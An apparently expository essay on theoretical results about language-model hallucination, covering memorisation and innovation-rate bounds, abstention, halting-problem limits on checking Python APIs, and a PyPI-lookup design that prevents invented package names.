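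For example, suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on forever. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many, but the chance that it gets the next question wrong is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. The result requires correct training answers, and training questions from the same distribution as the questions people ask later. The proof uses a program that memorises its training data and returns an empty text for any other question. With enough data, the program has memorised the answers to nearly all the questions people ask.

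The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no training method can avoid this growth in the worst case. They don't conclude that real models need this much data, since real language has a lot of structure.

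Their result means that the diagonal argument can't explain why a model writes `read_yaml`. The cause must lie in the data or the training method. The memorising program is impractical as an assistant, but the same approach works for checking package names, because PyPI has fewer than a million and a program can store them all.

### Guessing beyond the training data

A more relevant proof, from *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026), concerns a model's innovation rate, which is the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data. The proof uses Kalai and Vempala's framework, in which all training statements are true, so every false statement the model produces is an innovation.

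To show that innovations are mostly false, they need two assumptions. The first is that true statements are rare, with at most K of them. The second is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If |U| is the number of unseen statements, then with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

Here ε is any number between K/|U| and 1, and the probability is over the possible worlds that fit the training data. Suppose a library has at most 1,000 real functions, there are ten million plausible names that the model has not seen, and ε is 0.01. The term K/(ε|U|) is then 1,000/100,000, or 0.01. If 5% of the model's output consists of unseen names, then with 99% probability at least 4.95% of the output is false.

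Changing how the model guesses doesn't prevent false names. If it spreads its guesses over many names, nearly all of them are false, and if it always picks the same name, that name is almost certainly false. More training data doesn't help either, as long as the model keeps producing names that aren't in the data and few such names are real. In this framework, the model can avoid false names completely only by producing no new names.

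#### How well the assumptions fit code

A program that calls `pd.read_csv` on a file called `march_sales.csv` may never have been written before, but it works. The bound therefore makes sense for names of functions and packages rather than for whole programs.

Naming conventions often make the second assumption wrong, even for names. Das and Srivastava extend the bound to cases where an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, which replaces K with rK. In the example, the average unseen name has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being real. If the average is that high and a convention makes some guesses right two thirds of the time, r is at least 6,667. The bound then holds with a probability of at most one third, so it is of little use.

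The paper's experiments used very simple models that predict each word from the few before it. After the models were trained on 2,350 customer reviews, their innovation rates closely matched the share of their output that human and AI judges didn't recognise as reviews. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this doesn't show the match would hold for current language models.

They also discuss two possible ways around the impossibility result. One is to treat the documents a model can retrieve as part of what it has seen. A model that only copies function names from the complete pandas reference would then have an innovation rate of zero for pandas functions. The other is feedback, which may let a model keep innovating while correcting its errors. A coding agent gets such feedback when a call to `read_yaml` raises an `AttributeError`.

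### A hierarchy of error rates

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a game between an algorithm and an opponent. Both know a collection of languages, each an infinite set of strings. The opponent secretly picks one language and reveals a new string from it at each step, eventually revealing them all. After each step, the algorithm must name a string in the language that the opponent has not yet revealed. The algorithm gets no feedback on whether it was right.

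Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues consider collections that are too large to number, and let the algorithm keep making errors forever. For every error rate above zero, up to 100%, they construct a collection for which some algorithm achieves that rate in the long run and none achieves a lower one.

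The construction can produce an error rate of 25% as follows. The strings come in blocks of four, and each block leads to five possible next blocks. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path through the blocks. After the opponent reveals the first, second or third string of a block, the algorithm can safely name one of the block's unrevealed strings. After the fourth, it has to guess where the path goes next, and the opponent picks a block that the algorithm has not guessed. The algorithm is therefore wrong once in every four steps.

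The collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers is at the top of the hierarchy. The opponent always reveals a number larger than any that either player has named, so every guess turns out to be wrong.

Software doesn't produce such collections. The source code that determines which calls a library accepts is a finite text, and one can number all finite texts by sorting them by length and then alphabetically. The possible sets of valid calls are therefore countable, and the hierarchy doesn't apply to them. But the positive result for countable collections is not much practical help. It sets no limit on how many errors the algorithm makes before it stops making them, and it assumes that an opponent eventually reveals every valid string, whereas training data leaves many out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm could also avoid errors by generating only a vanishing share of the language.

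### A database that can say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Their lower bounds, including the one based on the singleton rate, guarantee errors only for models that are close to calibrated. The database system is not, since it gives zero probability to most true statements. In a summary for OpenAI, they say hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, but accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

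The word "only" is slightly too strong. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't require calibration, so a post-trained model that keeps guessing when it has no basis for choosing will also hallucinate. Poor calibration reduces hallucination only if it results from the model guessing less.

The calculator also shows that a system can be reliable without repeating stored answers. Adding two numbers that nobody has added before counts as innovation, yet the calculator still gets the sum right, because the rules of arithmetic determine the answer. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true therefore doesn't hold for arithmetic.

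One could object that such a small system is hardly a language model. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer a question outside their training data. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about what the system is for. A general problem solver will make errors because it must answer everything, which a tool for choosing Python packages doesn't have to do.

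### What can a program decide about an API?

Some questions about software have answers that a program can always find, and others don't.

| Question | Can a program always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list? | Yes, by looking it up |
| Is `read_yaml` in the function list for pandas 3.1.0? | Yes, by looking it up |
| Will a given program ever create `pd.read_yaml` while it runs? | No |
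| Does a given function do what its documentation describes? | No |
| Will someone publish a package under this name tomorrow? | No, because it depends on what people decide |

The third question arises because Python lets a program add functions to a library while it runs:

```python
import pandas as pd

task()
pd.read_yaml = load_yaml
```

Here `task` stands for any computation that does not modify pandas and raises no error, and `load_yaml` is a function the programmer has already written. The program creates `pd.read_yaml` only if `task` finishes. A checker that could tell, for every possible `task`, whether the program creates `pd.read_yaml` would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. The same argument applies to checking whether a function behaves as documented, because a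 function that calls `task` before reading a file does so only if `task` finishes.

These results are about a single checker that handles every program. Most real programs never add anything to pandas, and a checker can easily handle those. It can also answer a question with a time limit, such as whether `pd.read_yaml` will exist within ten seconds, by running the program for ten seconds.

#### What abstention can't fix

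A checker can reply "I don't know" to the hard cases. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) examines the coverage of such a system, meaning the set of questions to which it gives a definite answer. Imamura shows that in some domains no error-free computable system can cover every question that has a provable answer. For example, in formal theories that include ordinary arithmetic, no such system can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it disproves.

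We can show the same for APIs. Suppose a checker predicts whether a program will create a given function, and that it always stops, never gives a wrong answer and may abstain. We write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then creates `pd.read_yaml` unless the checker answers "yes". Either "yes" or "no" would be wrong, so the checker must abstain. The program then creates the function, so the correct answer was "yes", but the checker could not give it.

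This problem doesn't arise in domains where a program can settle every question. Imamura's example is arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A fixed list of package names is a much simpler case. But Imamura points out that a language model won't necessarily use a correct method just because one exists.

#### Support and truth

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves a more limited result than the title suggests. When parts of a model compete over a fact that they all contain, no way of combining them can meet four conditions at once: reporting their information truthfully, adding no unearned confidence, keeping every relevant part involved and giving the best answer. Related theorems show that the combined answer can carry more confidence than its parts justify, but not that the answer is false. For example,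 a model could have too much confidence that `read_csv` exists and still be correct.

The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a system from checking names against an outside list. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, a program can check whether a body of approved evidence supports everything an answer claims. But an answer can pass this check and still be false if the evidence is wrong. If the pandas reference still listed a function that the developers had removed, a call to that function would pass the check and then fail when run.

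### A system that never names a missing package

The following system can't invent a package, however bad its language model is:

1. Every morning, a program saves the list of all packages on PyPI.
2. When a user describes a task, the model proposes one package name.
3. The program looks for exactly that name in the list.
4. If the name is there, the system prints "Try" and the name. Otherwise it prints "I can't suggest a package."

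Every name the system suggests was on PyPI that morning. An owner could delete a package by the afternoon, so a stricter version would query the registry directly before each answer.

The table compares this system with three others on 1,000 requests. The numbers are made up, though the 4% rate of invention is close to what Churilov measured. The third system, a version of Kalai and colleagues' database, answers only if a person has already matched the task to a suitable package.

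| System | Suitable package | Real but unsuitable | Invented | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 700 | 260 | 40 | 0 |
| Model with the PyPI list | 700 | 260 | 0 | 40 |
| Answers checked by a person | 450 | 0 | 0 | 550 |
| Always "I can't suggest a package" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The PyPI list removes every invented package. This leaves 40 requests unanswered, but none of them had a usable answer anyway. The list doesn't remove any of the 260 unsuitable packages. A check that removes those too also removes 250 good answers. If a suitable package earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, the checked answers score 450, the model with the list 440 and the model alone 400. With a smaller penalty for errors, the model with the list would score highest.

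The system also can't suggest a company's private packages or anything published since the morning. If it has a complete list of the functions in a fixed version of a library, it can say that a function doesn't exist rather than just abstain. For example, it can tell a user who asks for `read_yaml` that pandas 3.1.0 has no such function.

The system's largest limitation is that it can't explain its choice or write code, since free text from the model could contain other names. Checking the text for package names would help, but a program can build a name while it runs, for example by joining two strings, and then install that package. By the halting argument, no check made in advance can be right for every such program.

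A developer can get around this by checking each name at installation. If every install command has to go through the lookup in step 3, the system doesn't need to predict what the program will do. The model can write any code, and the lookup will block any install command for an unlisted package. The system can't guarantee that the program will finish, because a blocked installation may stop it halfway.
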